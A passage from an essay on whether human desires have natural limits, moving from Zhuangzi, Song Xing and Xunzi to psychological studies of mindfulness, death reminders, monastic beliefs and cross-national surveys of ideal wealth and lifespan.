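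The animals illustrate satiable wants. The mole's r* is the size of its belly, so a stream serves it as well as the Yellow River. This is a good reason not to want the empire as a possession, but it doesn't justify refusing the work of governing, so Xu You first has to say that Yao is doing the job well. He would have needed a different answer if the people had been starving, since sages in chapters 49, 67 and 81 of the *Daodejing* do care for others.

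Earlier in the same chapter, another small creature, a quail, is content but looks silly. It laughs at Peng, a giant bird that rises ninety thousand *li* (tens of thousands of kilometres) on its way to the southern darkness, and boasts that its own hop of ten or twelve yards is the best kind of flying. The writer then likens the quail to a proud man with just enough wisdom to fill one office. Guo Xiang, who edited the *Zhuangzi* about six centuries later, thought the two birds equally free because each did what suited its nature. But the plainer reading is that the quail is satisfied because it cannot imagine anything larger, whereas Xu You can, because the emperor has just offered it to him.

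### Never Enough and Sense of Harmony

The *Zhuangzi* also contains a debate, at the end of chapter 29, about whether anyone really prefers a modest amount. Zhuangzi himself probably had nothing to do with this chapter. Graham, in *Chuang Tzu*, places it in a "Yangist miscellany", linking it with followers of the thinker Yang Zhu, who put preserving one's own life above wealth and power.

Watson calls the speakers Never Enough and Sense of Harmony. Never Enough's Chinese name, Wuzu, contains the same word for "enough" as *zhi zu*. He begins by saying everybody wants reputation and profit. People gather round the rich and bow to them, and this honour brings long life, comfort and joy. He asks whether Sense of Harmony is too stupid to see these benefits or too weak to get them. Sense of Harmony answers that such people follow the crowd without knowing why they act as they do, and could own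 the whole empire and still not escape disaster.

Never Enough then makes his best argument. He says the rich can hire other people's courage, strength and wisdom, and even gain a reputation for virtue through them. Nobody has to be taught to enjoy music, beauty, good food and power, he says, because wanting them is part of human nature, and he asks who would refuse them.

If he is right, the theory that names create wants is at least partly wrong. People seem to enjoy food without being taught to. Honour is a harder case for him, since people can enjoy being bowed to only after they have learned what a bow means.

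Sense of Harmony says that a wise person who has too little looks for more and doesn't think himself greedy. Once he has enough, he stops, and he gives away any surplus without thinking himself noble. Sense of Harmony does not claim that appetites are learned. He says that Yao, who governed, and Xu You, who refused to, were both avoiding harm to their own lives, not seeking praise. Never Enough objects that people who live like this deny themselves everything sweet, like an invalid who lingers for years without dying.

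In the final speech, Sense of Harmony lists six evils that afflict the rich: disorder, suffering, disease, shame, worry and terror. The rich overeat, exhaust themselves pursuing power and cling to more than they can use. At home they fear thieves and surround themselves with towers and moats, and on the road they are afraid to walk alone. When disaster comes, they would give all their wealth for one day of the peace they used to have, but they cannot buy it back.

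Sense of Harmony gets the last word, but his list of six harms of wealth doesn't fully support his case. The terror of robbers comes from being rich in a country full of robbers. Someone with good police and a good doctor would avoid several of the six, and Never Enough could then ask again why anybody should refuse more. Sense of Harmony would have to base his answer on the man who cannot stop accumulating more than he could use, and not everyone who likes money is like that.

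### Song Xing's claim that people want little

Song Xing, a philosopher of the fourth century BC, went further than Sense of Harmony and held that people already want little. His writings have not survived, so we know of the claim mainly through an opponent, the Confucian Xunzi, who lived in the third century BC. In *Correct Doctrine*, the eighteenth chapter of Xunzi's book (Chinese text at the Chinese Text Project), Song Xing says that people are disposed to want little but wrongly suppose that they are disposed to want much. He led his followers in arguing for this with analogies, hoping that people would come to know how little they wanted.

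Song Xing's Chinese wording could mean that people have few desires or that they desire a small amount. The difference matters because someone might satisfy a hundred small desires but never satisfy a single desire for fame. Xunzi took Song Xing to mean that people desire a small amount.

Song Xing thought people were mistaken about what they desire. Epicurus and the Stoics thought people had false beliefs about pleasure or the good, and that these beliefs produced real desires. In Song Xing's view, a merchant who works for a third warehouse does not want one but mistakenly believes he does, much as someone might order a dish for years before noticing that he never much liked it.

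The last chapter of the *Zhuangzi* gives a friendlier picture of Song Xing. In Watson's translation, he and his companions travel about trying to end wars, and press their views on people who are tired of hearing them. They ask for only a small ration of rice, and keep thinking of the world's troubles even when hungry. His other famous doctrine was that an insult is no disgrace, so nobody need fight over one. Together the two doctrines would remove greed and wounded honour as reasons for war. His life shows that one determined man could want very little for himself, but he was hardly typical.

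### Xunzi's reply

Xunzi answers the doctrine about insults first. He says that people fight because they hate being insulted, whether or not they think it a disgrace. Jesters take abuse all day without fighting because they don't mind it, not because they have learned that it is no disgrace. A man whose pig has been stolen chases the thief with a sword, although no one thinks it disgraceful to lose a pig. Song Xing can therefore change people's opinion about disgrace and leave them just as angry. The same objection can be raised against any teacher, including a Stoic, who expects a feeling to disappear when an opinion changes.

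Xunzi then asks whether Song Xing denies that people want the finest colours, sounds, flavours and scents, and the greatest bodily ease. Song Xing's side concedes that they do. If so, Xunzi replies, claiming that people don't want much is like saying that someone loves beauty but dislikes Xi Shi, a woman famous for her beauty.

This argument moves too quickly from wanting the best to wanting a lot. A person may want the best soup in the city and only one bowl of it, and a man who longs for Xi Shi longs for one woman. The finest things tend to be scarce and expensive, so satisfying a wish for them can cost as much as satisfying a wish for more. But Song Xing could accept that people have all five desires and still say that each has a limit.

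Xunzi also argues from how the ancient kings governed. They rewarded people with riches and punished them by taking things away. The worthiest received the empire as their salary, the next a state, the next some land, and honest commoners enough food and clothing. If people really wanted little, the kings were rewarding them with what they did not want and punishing them by giving them what they wanted.

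Xunzi's argument is clever, but it shows only that people behave as if they wanted more, which Song Xing never denied. Song Xing said people were wrong about what they wanted, and a reward works on anyone who believes he wants it. Xunzi would have to add that such a mistake could hardly have lasted through every reign in history, though Epicurus and the Buddha thought mistakes on that scale were normal.

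In chapter 22, Xunzi turns to people who think that good order requires everyone to have few desires or none. Kline (2006), in *The Therapy of Desire in Early Confucianism*, identifies his targets as Daoists, Song Xing and possibly the Confucian Mengzi. According to Xunzi, those who want to eliminate desires have no means of guiding them and are disturbed merely because they exist. Having desires distinguishes the living from the dead, not order from chaos. (This hits the literal reading of "no desire" harder than it hits Song Xing, who thought there was little to reduce.)

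Xunzi's own solution depends on distinguishing what people desire from what they approve. Desires come from nature and arise whether or not anyone can satisfy them. The heart, which for Xunzi does the thinking, approves some actions and rejects others, and people act on what it approves. He argues that people want nothing more than to live, yet sometimes choose to die because they cannot approve of what they would have to do to survive. So it doesn't matter how many desires people have, as long as their hearts approve the right things.

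Scholars disagree about how far desire itself moves people to act in Xunzi's account. Robins, in *Xúnzǐ on Desire*, argues that for Xunzi desires do not motivate people, but are more like reports that the body needs something. Sung (2015), in *Ethical Transformation in the Xunzi*, also holds that only the heart can move a person to act. A participant in an online discussion that Robins started replied that if desire had no force, the heart would have nothing to stop. Xunzi does describe the heart stopping people whose desires go further than their actions, which seems to support the reply.

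They also disagree about whether good training changes desires. Kline thinks that students who repeatedly do what they approve under a teacher's guidance, following the rituals that gave each person a role and a share of goods, acquire new dispositions, which produce new desires. Robins thinks Xunzi treats desires as constants of human nature. The evidence is mixed. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that one passage in Xunzi's book says a gentleman has no desire for what is wrong, and another says a sage has no desires at all. Liu Xiang compiled the book some two centuries after Xunzi, and Hutton, in *Prologue to the "Zhengming" Chapter of the Xunzi*, thinks the discussion of desire in chapter 22 may have begun as a separate essay.

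Xunzi says that even a gatekeeper cannot get rid of his desires, and even an emperor cannot satisfy his completely, though he can come close. He compares this to a traveller who wants to go south and doesn't turn back north just because he can never reach the end of the south. So Xunzi doesn't reject a desire just because it can never be fully satisfied. Seneca, writing about three centuries later, condemned the desire for wealth for that reason.

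Even when people's desires have no limit, they have to share a limited supply of goods. In Knoblock's translation, *Xunzi Excerpts*, Xunzi explains that ritual began because people seek what they desire, and if nobody sets limits, they fight over it and all become poor. The ancient kings therefore gave each rank its portion to keep desires and goods in balance. These portions were very unequal. In chapter 18, Xunzi approvingly describes the emperor's embroidered silks, rare delicacies and more than a hundred attendants, and says that no retirement could be more comfortable.

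Yet Xunzi ends up closer to his opponents than this suggests. Also in chapter 18, in an argument about grave robbery, he says that the sage kings made everyone prosperous, so that people knew what was enough (*zhi zu*) and nobody could pile up an excess. In his version, contentment follows prosperity and good laws, and people don't have to unlearn anything. Hutton finds a similar thought at the end of chapter 22, where people who pursue their desires without restraint live in fear and cannot enjoy what they get, while those who restrain the pursuit learn to be satisfied with less. Xunzi adds that a calm person can enjoy coarse cloth and vegetable soup and, if given the empire, would do a great deal for it and take few private pleasures from it.

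### What would decide between them

Xunzi cited rewards as evidence, and Song Xing could cite his own small ration of rice, but each could explain the other's evidence. Their theories and the Daoist theory about names differ more clearly in other cases.

| Case | Song Xing | The *Daodejing* on names | Xunzi |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adults become convinced that they need little | They stop seeking more | They go on wanting more while they still rank things | They still want more, but may no longer approve of seeking it |
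| Children grow up without seeing luxuries | They want little | They want little | They want the best they know of |
| A rich man receives a second fortune | He has no real use for it | He learns finer distinctions and wants more | He is pleased, and wants more |

The entries are inferences, since none of these writers proposed a test. The most useful test would involve adults who know luxury, feel secure, and can take as much as they like for free with nobody watching. Most people in rainy countries already have drinking water on these terms and take only a modest amount, so Song Xing is right about water. Rank is different, because people who want to stand above their neighbours can't all succeed, however much there is to go round. Song Xing would have to show that they don't really want to, and it is hard to imagine an experiment in which rank still matters when nobody is watching.

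An observer also cannot settle the question by measuring how much people take. Suppose a gatekeeper on a small salary refuses every bribe for thirty years. Song Xing would say he never wanted the money, while Xunzi would say he wanted it the whole time but did not approve of taking it. To decide between them, someone would have to find out whether he kept thinking about the money after he refused it.

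## Does contemplative training reduce what people want?

Psychologists cannot observe desire directly, so they ask people about their wants or give them a chance to take more than their share. They then compare people who have had some contemplative training with people who have had none. The training is usually far less demanding than what the Buddha or Epictetus prescribed. Much of it teaches mindfulness, which psychologists define as open attention to present experience without judging or analysing it. Buddhist monks also learn to look for the drawbacks of whatever they crave, so studies of mindfulness courses test only part of their method.

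### Wanting less money, or minding less

Brown, Kasser and colleagues (2009), in *When what one has is enough*, found in three surveys that more mindful people saw a smaller gap between the money they had and the money they wanted. The researchers measured mindfulness with fifteen questions about lapses of attention, such as how often people listen to someone with one ear while doing something else. The correlation between mindfulness and the gap was −0.19 among 221 British undergraduates and −0.18 among 200 American adults, for whom the researchers measured the gap differently. In each of these two groups, mindfulness accounted for only 3 or 4 per cent of the variation in the gap. The correlation was stronger, at −0.44, among 74 working adults in one American city, and it shrank but did not disappear when the researchers allowed for income, savings, debt and net worth.

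These surveys can't show that mindfulness closes the gap, because people who are content with their finances may find it easier to pay attention. Brown and colleagues therefore followed two groups, each through a four-week retreat in northern California with ten to twelve hours of meditation a day. Of the 77 people who began the study, 69 completed it. The second group filled in the questionnaires for a month before its own retreat, so that the researchers could compare the two groups while only the first was meditating.

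The retreats made people much more mindful by their own account. On one of the two mindfulness scales, scores were a full standard deviation higher a month after the retreat than before it. The money gap hardly moved. On a scale from 1 to 7.5, it averaged 3.13 before the retreat, 2.88 at the end and 2.95 a month later. That fall of about an eighth of a standard deviation (d = 0.12) just missed the usual threshold for statistical significance. When Brown and colleagues compared the first group with the group still waiting, they found no significant difference in how much the gap had changed. A comparison of 36 people with 33 could easily miss an effect this small, so the retreat may have had a small effect, but a large one is unlikely.

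Brown and colleagues then looked at individuals, and found that those whose mindfulness had risen most also tended to report the largest fall in the gap. They take this as support for their view that mindfulness helps people to want what they have. But participants rated both their own attention and their own finances, so being in a good mood after the retreat might have made all their answers more positive. Brown and colleagues admit that the atmosphere of the retreat could have raised people's wellbeing first and their mindfulness afterwards.

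In the student survey and the retreat study, Brown and colleagues measured the gap by averaging people's answers to two questions: how closely their financial situation approached what they wanted, and how acceptable they found the difference. The measured gap can therefore shrink because people want less or because they are less bothered by not having what they want.

Suppose a woman earns $40,000 and wants $60,000, and before a retreat she answers 3 to both questions. The researchers reverse the scores so that a higher number means a bigger gap, which turns her answers into 5 and 6, an average of 5.5. If she still wants $60,000 after the retreat but has stopped fretting about it, she might answer 3 and 6, for a reversed average of 4. If she now wants only $45,000 and finds it slightly easier to accept being $5,000 short, she might answer 5 and 4. Her reversed average would again be 4, even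 though the amount she wants fell only in this second case.

A Stoic would be satisfied with the first outcome, since she could still prefer the larger income without longing for it. Estimating how many resources contented people would use requires knowing about the second, but nobody asked the retreatants how much money they wanted. The national survey comes closer. Brown and colleagues measured how important financial success was to people and subtracted how far they thought they had achieved it. The resulting score falls when people care less about being rich, but also when they feel richer.

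The retreatants probably didn't narrow the gap by earning more, since few people get a raise during a retreat. So if the small change was real, it probably came from a change in their wants or their attitude. Brown and colleagues suggest that mindful people might enjoy the present enough to need fewer purchases, or might just become more accepting of their circumstances.

### Values and purchases

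If training reduces wants, people should eventually buy less. A German project called BiNKA tested a similar idea with a mindfulness course that dealt with consumption. In *Meditating for the Planet*, Geiger, Fischer and Schrader compared university students and employees who took the course with people who had not, studying 60 students and 71 employees in all. The course made both the students and the employees more mindful, but the researchers found no evidence that it changed how sustainably people consumed or what they thought about sustainable consumption. Nor did it bring people's purchases closer to the attitudes they already held.

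They did find signs that people in both groups had become less materialistic, and the students also reported greater wellbeing. *Mindfulness Training at School*, a related trial with 85 fifteen-year-olds, measured materialism by asking how far the pupils agreed with statements such as that the things people own reveal a lot about how successful they are. A pupil who stops believing this has given up what Epicurus called an empty opinion, and on his theory the desires that depended on it should go too. The eight-week course covered food and clothing, but it had only minor effects on what the pupils did.

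Geiger and colleagues suggest that a change in values might influence purchases in the long run, but people can also learn to disapprove of materialism and go on shopping as before. Xunzi would have predicted roughly this of anyone whose opinions change while their desires stay the same. Sustainable consumption is also an imperfect measure of how much someone wants. A family that switches to organic food and better-made coats may consume more sustainably while spending more, and a miser who buys the cheapest of everything scores badly despite spending little. The finding is evidence against the idea that a short course automatically reduces consumption, but it is weaker evidence about whether people would settle for less.

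### Imagining one's own death

Epictetus said that people who think about death every day will never desire anything to excess. Psychologists have found that a reminder of death can have the opposite effect. *Greed, Death, and Values* (Cozzolino, Staples and colleagues, 2004) reviews experiments in which people who wrote about their own death then predicted that they would be richer and spend more on pleasure in the future. The usual explanation, terror management theory, is that people frightened by death cling harder to whatever their culture admires, which in a commercial society includes wealth. Lucretius gave a similar explanation for the man who hurries between his two houses.

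But many people who have nearly died say they no longer care about possessions. Cozzolino and colleagues thought the difference lay in how people think about death. People who come close to dying face a particular death, look back over their lives and consider how others feel, whereas laboratory studies usually have people think about death in general. The researchers wrote a story in which the reader wakes in a friend's apartment on the twentieth floor of a burning building, tries the door and the window, and realizes there is no way out. Students imagined this happening to them, then answered four questions about their thoughts, how they would handle their last moments, the life they had led, and how their families would react.

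To measure greed, the researchers gave each student an envelope of raffle tickets for a $100 gift certificate and let them take as many as they liked in private. The students believed that three others had already taken tickets from the envelope and that later participants would get whatever was left. In fact, every envelope held 20 tickets in the first experiment and 22 in the other two.

The students had also rated how much they valued money, fame and good looks (extrinsic values) compared with self-acceptance, friendship and community (intrinsic values). Cozzolino and colleagues report results for students one standard deviation above and below the average on this scale. The table gives the change in tickets taken after the death exercise. The last column is the midpoint of the two before it, because the model assumes that the effect changes in a straight line.

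| Experiment | Comparison group | Strongly extrinsic | Weakly extrinsic | Average student |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (48 students) | Imagined a pleasant day out | −2.6 | +1.3 | −0.6 |
| 2 (56 students) | Read about the same fire, then answered unrelated questions | −3.0 | +1.9 | −0.6 |
| 3 (90 students in three groups) | Wrote about their own death in general terms | −3.5 | +1.7 | −0.9 |

The fall among strongly extrinsic students was statistically significant in the first and third experiments and just short of significance in the second. The other students showed an increase in all three experiments. None of these increases was significant, but Cozzolino and colleagues acknowledge that they might reflect a real effect. If so, imagining their own deaths made the students more alike without making them take much less overall. On average, students left less than one extra ticket in the envelope.

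The third experiment also had a group who wrote about their favourite music. Among strongly extrinsic students, those who did the death exercise took about 1.8 fewer tickets than those who wrote about music, but the difference was not significant. Part of the larger contrast in the table therefore seems to arise because students who wrote about death in general took more tickets than they otherwise would have.

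The experiments have other limitations. Cozzolino and colleagues left out students who took no tickets because they suspected some had misunderstood the instructions. This removed 47 of 241 people over the three experiments, presumably including some of the least greedy. Putting those students back in did not change the results. Most participants were young women studying psychology at one Californian university. The whole procedure took about half an hour, so nobody knows whether the effect lasted until the next day.

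Every ticket a student took in the raffle also reduced someone else's chance of winning. A student might therefore leave more tickets because she no longer cared about the prize, which is what Epictetus promised his students, or because she cared more about the next person. Students who had imagined the fire devoted about a quarter of their writing to other people, compared with an eighth for those who had considered death in general, which gives some support to the second explanation.

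### Monks who would keep the medicine

Buddhist teachers say people fear death because they believe in a self that persists, and that those who lose this belief become less afraid and more generous. In *Death and the Self* (2018), Nichols, Strohminger and colleagues tested both predictions by comparing Tibetan monastics living in India with lay Tibetans, Bhutanese Buddhists, Hindus from around Varanasi, and Christian and nonreligious Americans.

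The monastics had certainly learned the doctrine. The researchers asked people how connected they would be to their future selves, on a scale from 0 (completely different) to 100 (exactly the same). Averaged across one week, one year and five years ahead, the Americans' rating was 79 and the monastics' was 6. All sixty monastics gave zero for five years ahead. When asked what helped them cope with the prospect of dying, 95 per cent of the monastics ticked the statement that no self stays the same over time.

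Nichols and colleagues then gave a larger sample, including 300 monastics, a questionnaire on what frightened them about dying within a year. Four of its items concerned the destruction of the self. They also asked thirty senior Buddhist scholars to answer as a good Buddhist should. In a separate task, participants imagined having six months to live and holding the only dose of a medicine that would give them six months more. They said whether they would give it to a stranger with the same disease if it gave the stranger one more month, two months, and so on up to more than five years.

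| Group | Fear of losing the self (1 to 7) | Would keep the medicine even if it gave the stranger over five years |
|---|---|---|
| Tibetan monastics | 5.74 | 72.1% |
| Hindus | 3.27 | 34.3% |
| Nonreligious Americans | 3.33 | 31.2% |
| Christian Americans | 3.11 | 25.7% |
| Bhutanese Buddhists | 3.63 | Not asked |
| Lay Tibetans | 3.04 | Not asked |
| Scholars, on how a good Buddhist should answer | 2.23 | Not asked |

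Both predictions failed. The monastics feared losing the self far more than anyone else did, and most of them would not give up six months of life to give a stranger ten times as much. In the medicine task, they kept the dose more often than the other groups by about a standard deviation. The true difference may be larger, since most monastics chose the most self-interested answer available and the researchers can't tell how much extra life for the stranger would have changed their minds. But across all 31 items on fear of death, including worries about family and punishment after death, the monastics scored about the same as most other groups.

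The result is relevant to the wants discussed earlier because people can want more life without limit. Epicurus thought a mind that understood pleasure would not need more time. These monastics had studied and accepted an argument with a similar conclusion, but they still wanted the six months.

Some of the monastics may have misread the fear questionnaire. Its scale ran from 1 for "totally correct" to 7 for "totally incorrect", and the researchers reversed the scores afterwards. If the monastics had read the scale backwards, their true score would have been 2.26, almost exactly what the scholars recommended. But for this to explain the result, the mistake would have to be common among monastics and rare among lay Tibetans, who read the same translation. It also could not explain the results of the medicine task, which used no such scale.

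Nichols and colleagues consider other explanations. The monastics may have been more honest than everyone else about what they would do. They may also have thought that a monk's life would do more good than a stranger's, so keeping the medicine need not have been selfish. The researchers can't rule these out, because the choices were hypothetical and the participants didn't explain their reasons. They also didn't give the medicine task to lay Tibetans, so they can't separate the effect of monastic education from that of being Tibetan or living in exile. And people who are unusually troubled by death may be more likely to enter a monastery.

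Nichols and colleagues suggest that the monastics believed the doctrine without having absorbed it. People remember their first kiss as something that happened to them and anticipate next week as something that will happen to them. The researchers think these experiences maintain a sense of being the same person, whatever someone's philosophy. They point out that Tibetan Buddhists already distinguish between a belief in the self that comes from bad philosophy, which argument can remove, and an innate belief, which only prolonged meditation can remove. None of the monastics in the study was a long-term meditator.

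A Buddhist can therefore accept the findings. Like the monks whom the Buddha reminded about the raft, the monastics could give all the correct answers. The study is stronger evidence against anyone who expects argument alone to change what people want. The Stoics did not expect that, since they also set their students exercises, and a Stoic could say that the monastics had never really assented to the doctrine they recited. But the explanation that training failed because the monastics had not meditated enough will fit every disappointing result unless someone says beforehand how much meditation is enough.

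### Feeling free from greed

Most of the evidence that contemplative training reduces what people want comes from self-reports, and there is some reason to think that meditation affects how people describe themselves. In *Mind-Body Practices and the Self*, Gebauer and colleagues (2018) tested the common belief that yoga and meditation quiet the ego, expecting to find the opposite. People tend to think well of themselves in whatever they care about, and practising a skill makes them care about it more, so someone who practises kindness might take pride in being kinder than others.

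Researchers followed 93 yoga students for 15 weeks and 162 meditators for four weeks. Participants filled in questionnaires sometimes after practising and sometimes without having practised, so the researchers could compare each person's answers with and without practice. To measure self-enhancement, the tendency to see oneself too favourably, they asked participants to compare themselves with the average person in the study, asked about their self-esteem, and used a scale of communal narcissism, with statements such as "I am the most caring person in my social surrounding".

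According to the article's supplement, yoga raised people's view of their own skill relative to their classmates' by 0.15 of a standard deviation, communal narcissism by 0.21 and self-esteem by 0.29. Meditation had smaller effects, raising people's opinion of themselves relative to others by 0.13 and self-esteem by 0.07. Its effect on communal narcissism, 0.04, was too small to distinguish from zero. Years of practice made no difference in either experiment, which counts against the reply that only beginners become conceited.

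The meditators compared themselves with others on ten qualities, including being "free from greed". Even when they had not been meditating, they rated themselves above average on the ten taken together, with a mean of 51 on a scale where 41 meant average, and meditating raised the figure. They can't all have been right if by average they meant the average participant in the study. Gebauer and colleagues analysed the ten qualities as a group, so the result may not hold for greed in particular. Still, anyone who asks meditators whether they have become less greedy should expect some of them to say yes because they rate themselves too favourably. This affects the BiNKA findings on materialism more than the raffle, where the researchers could count tickets.

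The result has held up fairly well. In *Mind-Body Practices and Self-Enhancement*, Vaughan-Johnston and colleagues (2021) ran preregistered replications of both experiments with 97 Canadian yoga students and 300 Canadian university students. They again found more self-enhancement after practice. The proposed cause was that practice makes the skill more central to people's view of themselves. They did not clearly find this effect in their own data, but it appeared when they added the original data. FORRT's *Mind-Body Practices and the Self*, an entry in an online atlas of replications, therefore records the outcome as mixed.

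None of this shows that meditators want more. The effects are small, and higher self-esteem is not a desire for more resources. Some participants may also have felt better about themselves because they had been kinder that week. But the early Buddhists knew that contentment could become a source of pride, and their ideal monk does not think himself better than others because he is content. Someone who stops wanting a larger house and starts wanting to be the most contented person in the street has replaced a desire that money could satisfy with one that depends on how they compare with their neighbours.

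*Yoga and Meditation May Enhance, Not Diminish, Our Sense of Self*, an Association for Psychological Science report on the research, raises the possibility that people practise differently in countries where Buddhism developed. Gebauer thinks this is unlikely to matter, because studies of self-enhancement in those populations also fit his theory. Finding out whether people there want less in general would require surveys of whole countries.

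### Beginners, volunteers and masters

The people on the Californian retreats had meditated for 13.5 years on average, and some for as long as 31. If practice reduces wants, much of the reduction could have happened before Brown and colleagues studied them. One more month would then add little, so we would expect a small effect even if the Buddha was right about this.

The researchers' figures do not settle this. On the same two questions about money, the retreatants began with an average gap of 3.13, compared with 3.27 for the British undergraduates and 4.51 for the working adults in the American city. The retreatants look more contented than the working adults, but they also earned nearly twice as much, about $63,000 a year against $34,000, and were some fifteen years older. In the surveys, older people tended to report smaller gaps. The retreatants had also chosen to spend a month in silence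 and could afford to do it. People who don't care much about money may be more likely to take up meditation and keep at it, so even if long-term meditators were very contented, that would not show that meditation was the cause.

Very advanced practitioners are harder to study. *Death and Happiness* is an ethnographic account of *tukdam*, a meditation that accomplished Tibetan Buddhists practise as they die. It reports that both monastics and laypeople used the thought of death to combat "limitless desire and attachment", and argues that this can turn the fear of death into clarity and joy. This contrasts sharply with the frightened monastics in the questionnaire study. The two findings are compatible, because the ethnography describes how people use a practice, while the questionnaire study measured people who mostly had not taken it far. But an ethnographer who visits admired masters meets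 people for whom the training worked, and hears little from those who gave up.

A randomized trial would deal with the problem of volunteers, but nobody can assign people at random to thirty years in a monastery. Researchers therefore have firm evidence about brief training, which the traditions never expected to achieve much, but weak evidence about the long training on which the traditions' claims depend. No measure of desire can show whether a person changed by such training knows her own wants better or simply has different ones.

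Researchers could still learn more from short training if they measured how much people want. They could easily adapt Seneca's exercise. A randomly chosen half of a group of volunteers would live on the cheapest food and sleep on a pallet for four days, while the rest carried on as usual. Afterwards everyone would name the lowest income they would accept for the next ten years in return for some fixed benefit, such as an extra day off each week. If Seneca was right, those who had slept on the pallet should name a lower figure, because they would have found the condition they feared bearable. If they only felt calmer about money, their answers to Brown's second question would change but the figure would not.

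The same volunteers could then ask for a sum of money to divide between themselves and strangers, without their choice leaving anyone else with less. Cozzolino's raffle could not show whether a student had stopped wanting the prize or wanted someone else to have it. In this version, people who had lost interest in money altogether would have no reason to care how much there was to divide, while people who had only stopped wanting it for themselves would ask for as much as possible and give it away.

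## Do people in cultures shaped by these traditions want less?

Few people in Japan or India have spent a month in silent meditation, but most grew up with customs and sayings influenced by Buddhism, Daoism or a related tradition. If this limited exposure is enough to moderate desire, the effect might appear in national surveys.

Hornsey, Bain and colleagues (2018), in *How Much Is Enough in a Perfect World?*, asked people how much of a good thing they would choose if there were no limit. They surveyed 2,392 people in nine countries and regions, then 5,650 in 27, excluding those who failed an attention check.

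### Choosing a perfect life

Respondents chose their ideal levels of health, freedom, happiness, pleasure and self-esteem on scales from 0 to 100. A score of 100 meant continuous pleasure on one scale and a life without sadness on another. They also wrote down their ideal IQ and how long they would like to live, first if they aged normally and then if a pill kept them young. They could answer "forever".

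Hornsey and colleagues called a culture holistic if its main influences were Buddhism, Confucianism, Hinduism, Jainism or Daoism. China, Hong Kong, India and Japan qualified in the first survey, and South Korea and Singapore joined them in the second. The researchers expected people in these cultures to believe that good and bad experiences depend on each other, that everything changes, and that a person is inseparable from their social setting. Someone who thinks this way might consider unbroken happiness an immodest ideal, or a pointless one because it could not last.

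| Ideal for oneself | First survey: holistic | First survey: others | Second survey: holistic | Second survey: others |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average of the five scales | 74.4 | 80.0 | 71.8 | 78.2 |
| IQ | 118 | 127 | 125 | 128 |
| Median lifespan, ageing normally | 85 | 90 | 85 | 90 |
| Median lifespan, with eternal youth | 100 | 150 | 100 | 150 |

On the five scales, the two groups differed by nearly 0.4 of a standard deviation in both surveys, but the type of culture accounted for only 3 or 4 per cent of the variation between people. Most respondents everywhere chose less than the maximum. In the first survey, more than a third wanted perfect health, but fewer than one in ten wanted happiness with no sadness at all.

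The lifespans people chose are more relevant to how much they want, because those answers had no upper limit. Half the respondents in the holistic cultures would choose to live to 100 or less even if they stayed young, and only 29 per cent of everyone in the first survey wanted to live for ever. The national medians are erratic, however. The Chinese median with eternal youth was 199.5 years in the first survey, the highest of the nine, and 120 in the second. Indonesia, which the researchers did not class as holistic, had a median of 100, and Sweden and Mexico each had a median of 110.

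The five scales are a poor measure of what the traditions taught. An Epicurean who thought pleasure was complete once pain had gone could choose 100 for pleasure and still need only bread, water and a few friends. A Stoic would want complete happiness, and a Buddhist monk seeks a happiness that leaves nothing more to desire. Choosing 75 for happiness suggests a belief that a good life includes some sadness, which is closer to the Chinese idea of yin and yang than to the end of craving. That choice also doesn't determine how many resources a person would use, since someone who wanted to be three-quarters happy could also want to live for a thousand years.

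### Cautious answers or modest wishes

People in some countries avoid the ends of any rating scale, which may make their desires look more moderate than they are. Hornsey and colleagues give three reasons to doubt that this explains their result. The difference also appeared for ideal IQ and lifespan, where people wrote in a number instead of using a scale. The Philippines and Indonesia, which are Asian and collectivist (people put the group before the individual) but not holistic, had the third- and fourth-highest personal ideals of the 27 nations. The two groups of cultures hardly differed when people used similar scales to describe an ideal society.

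The lifespans are good evidence against the objection. The IQ scores are weaker evidence, because the difference in the second survey was very small. South Koreans had the lowest average of any nation on the five scales, at 64, yet their average ideal IQ of 132 was the third highest. They may care especially about intelligence, but people who avoid high numbers only on scales would answer this way too. Their ideals for society were also the lowest of the 27 nations.

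Hornsey and colleagues admit a larger gap, that they never measured holistic thinking but inferred it from where people lived. They tested whether collectivism explained the results better and found that it predicted almost nothing. That removes one rival explanation, but many other differences between Japan and Peru could also explain the results.

### Ideals for oneself and for society

For the ideal society, respondents chose levels of friendliness, morality, equal opportunity, ambition, safety from crime, freedom, creativity, technology and national security in their own country. In the first survey, the holistic cultures averaged 71.2 and the non-holistic cultures 72.6. Hornsey and colleagues found no reliable overall difference in either survey, although in the second, people in the non-holistic cultures wanted more freedom and creativity.

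If people in holistic cultures moderate what they want for themselves but not what they want for others, these traditions might reduce only self-regarding desires. Hornsey and colleagues offer two possible explanations for this contrast. People who see themselves as connected to everyone else might think modesty appropriate in what they want for themselves but not for the group. Or respondents might have found a perfect society harder to imagine than a perfect life, so their answers varied too randomly to show a difference.

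The researchers' national figures from the second survey suggest another possibility. The table below averages them, giving each nation equal weight.

| Nations in the second survey | Ideals for oneself | Ideals for society |
|---|---|---|
| Six holistic | 72.0 | 69.9 |
| Six English-speaking (Australia, Canada, Ireland, New Zealand, UK, US) | 80.0 | 78.0 |
| Five Latin American | 79.2 | 67.9 |
| Seven in continental Europe, including Russia | 75.3 | 70.1 |
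| Indonesia, the Philippines and South Africa | 79.9 | 75.4 |

Compared with English speakers, people in the holistic cultures wanted about eight points less both for themselves and for society. Only the comparison with Latin America shows a large contrast between ideals for oneself and ideals for society. The overall result for society therefore comes partly from averaging countries with high ideals for society and countries with low ones. That result is also imprecise. In the second survey, the estimated difference in ideals for society was 0.15 of a standard deviation, with a margin of error from about −0.1 to 0.4. The difference in ideals for oneself was 0.39, so the two differences could be equally large.

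Ideals for society are also only loosely related to concern for others. A respondent who wants less crime would herself be safer if it fell, and one who wants more ambition in her country may not be thinking about anybody's welfare. The researchers did not ask how many people should enjoy the ideal society, and someone who cares about others could want that number to grow without limit.

### A free choice of lottery prize

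Hornsey and colleagues also asked people for their ideal income, but the answers were unusable because some respondents apparently gave a weekly or monthly figure. Bain and Bongiorno (2022) found a better way to ask about money in *Evidence from 33 countries challenges the assumption of unlimited wants*. They asked 7,860 people to imagine their "absolutely ideal life" and choose a lottery to enter. The eight prizes ranged from $10,000 to $100 billion, each ten times the last (Bain, 2022, *How much money do people want to achieve their ideal life?*). The odds were the same for every prize, so choosing a larger sum required no extra work or risk.

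Between 8 and 39 per cent of people in each country chose $100 billion. In 86 per cent of countries, most people chose $10 million or less.

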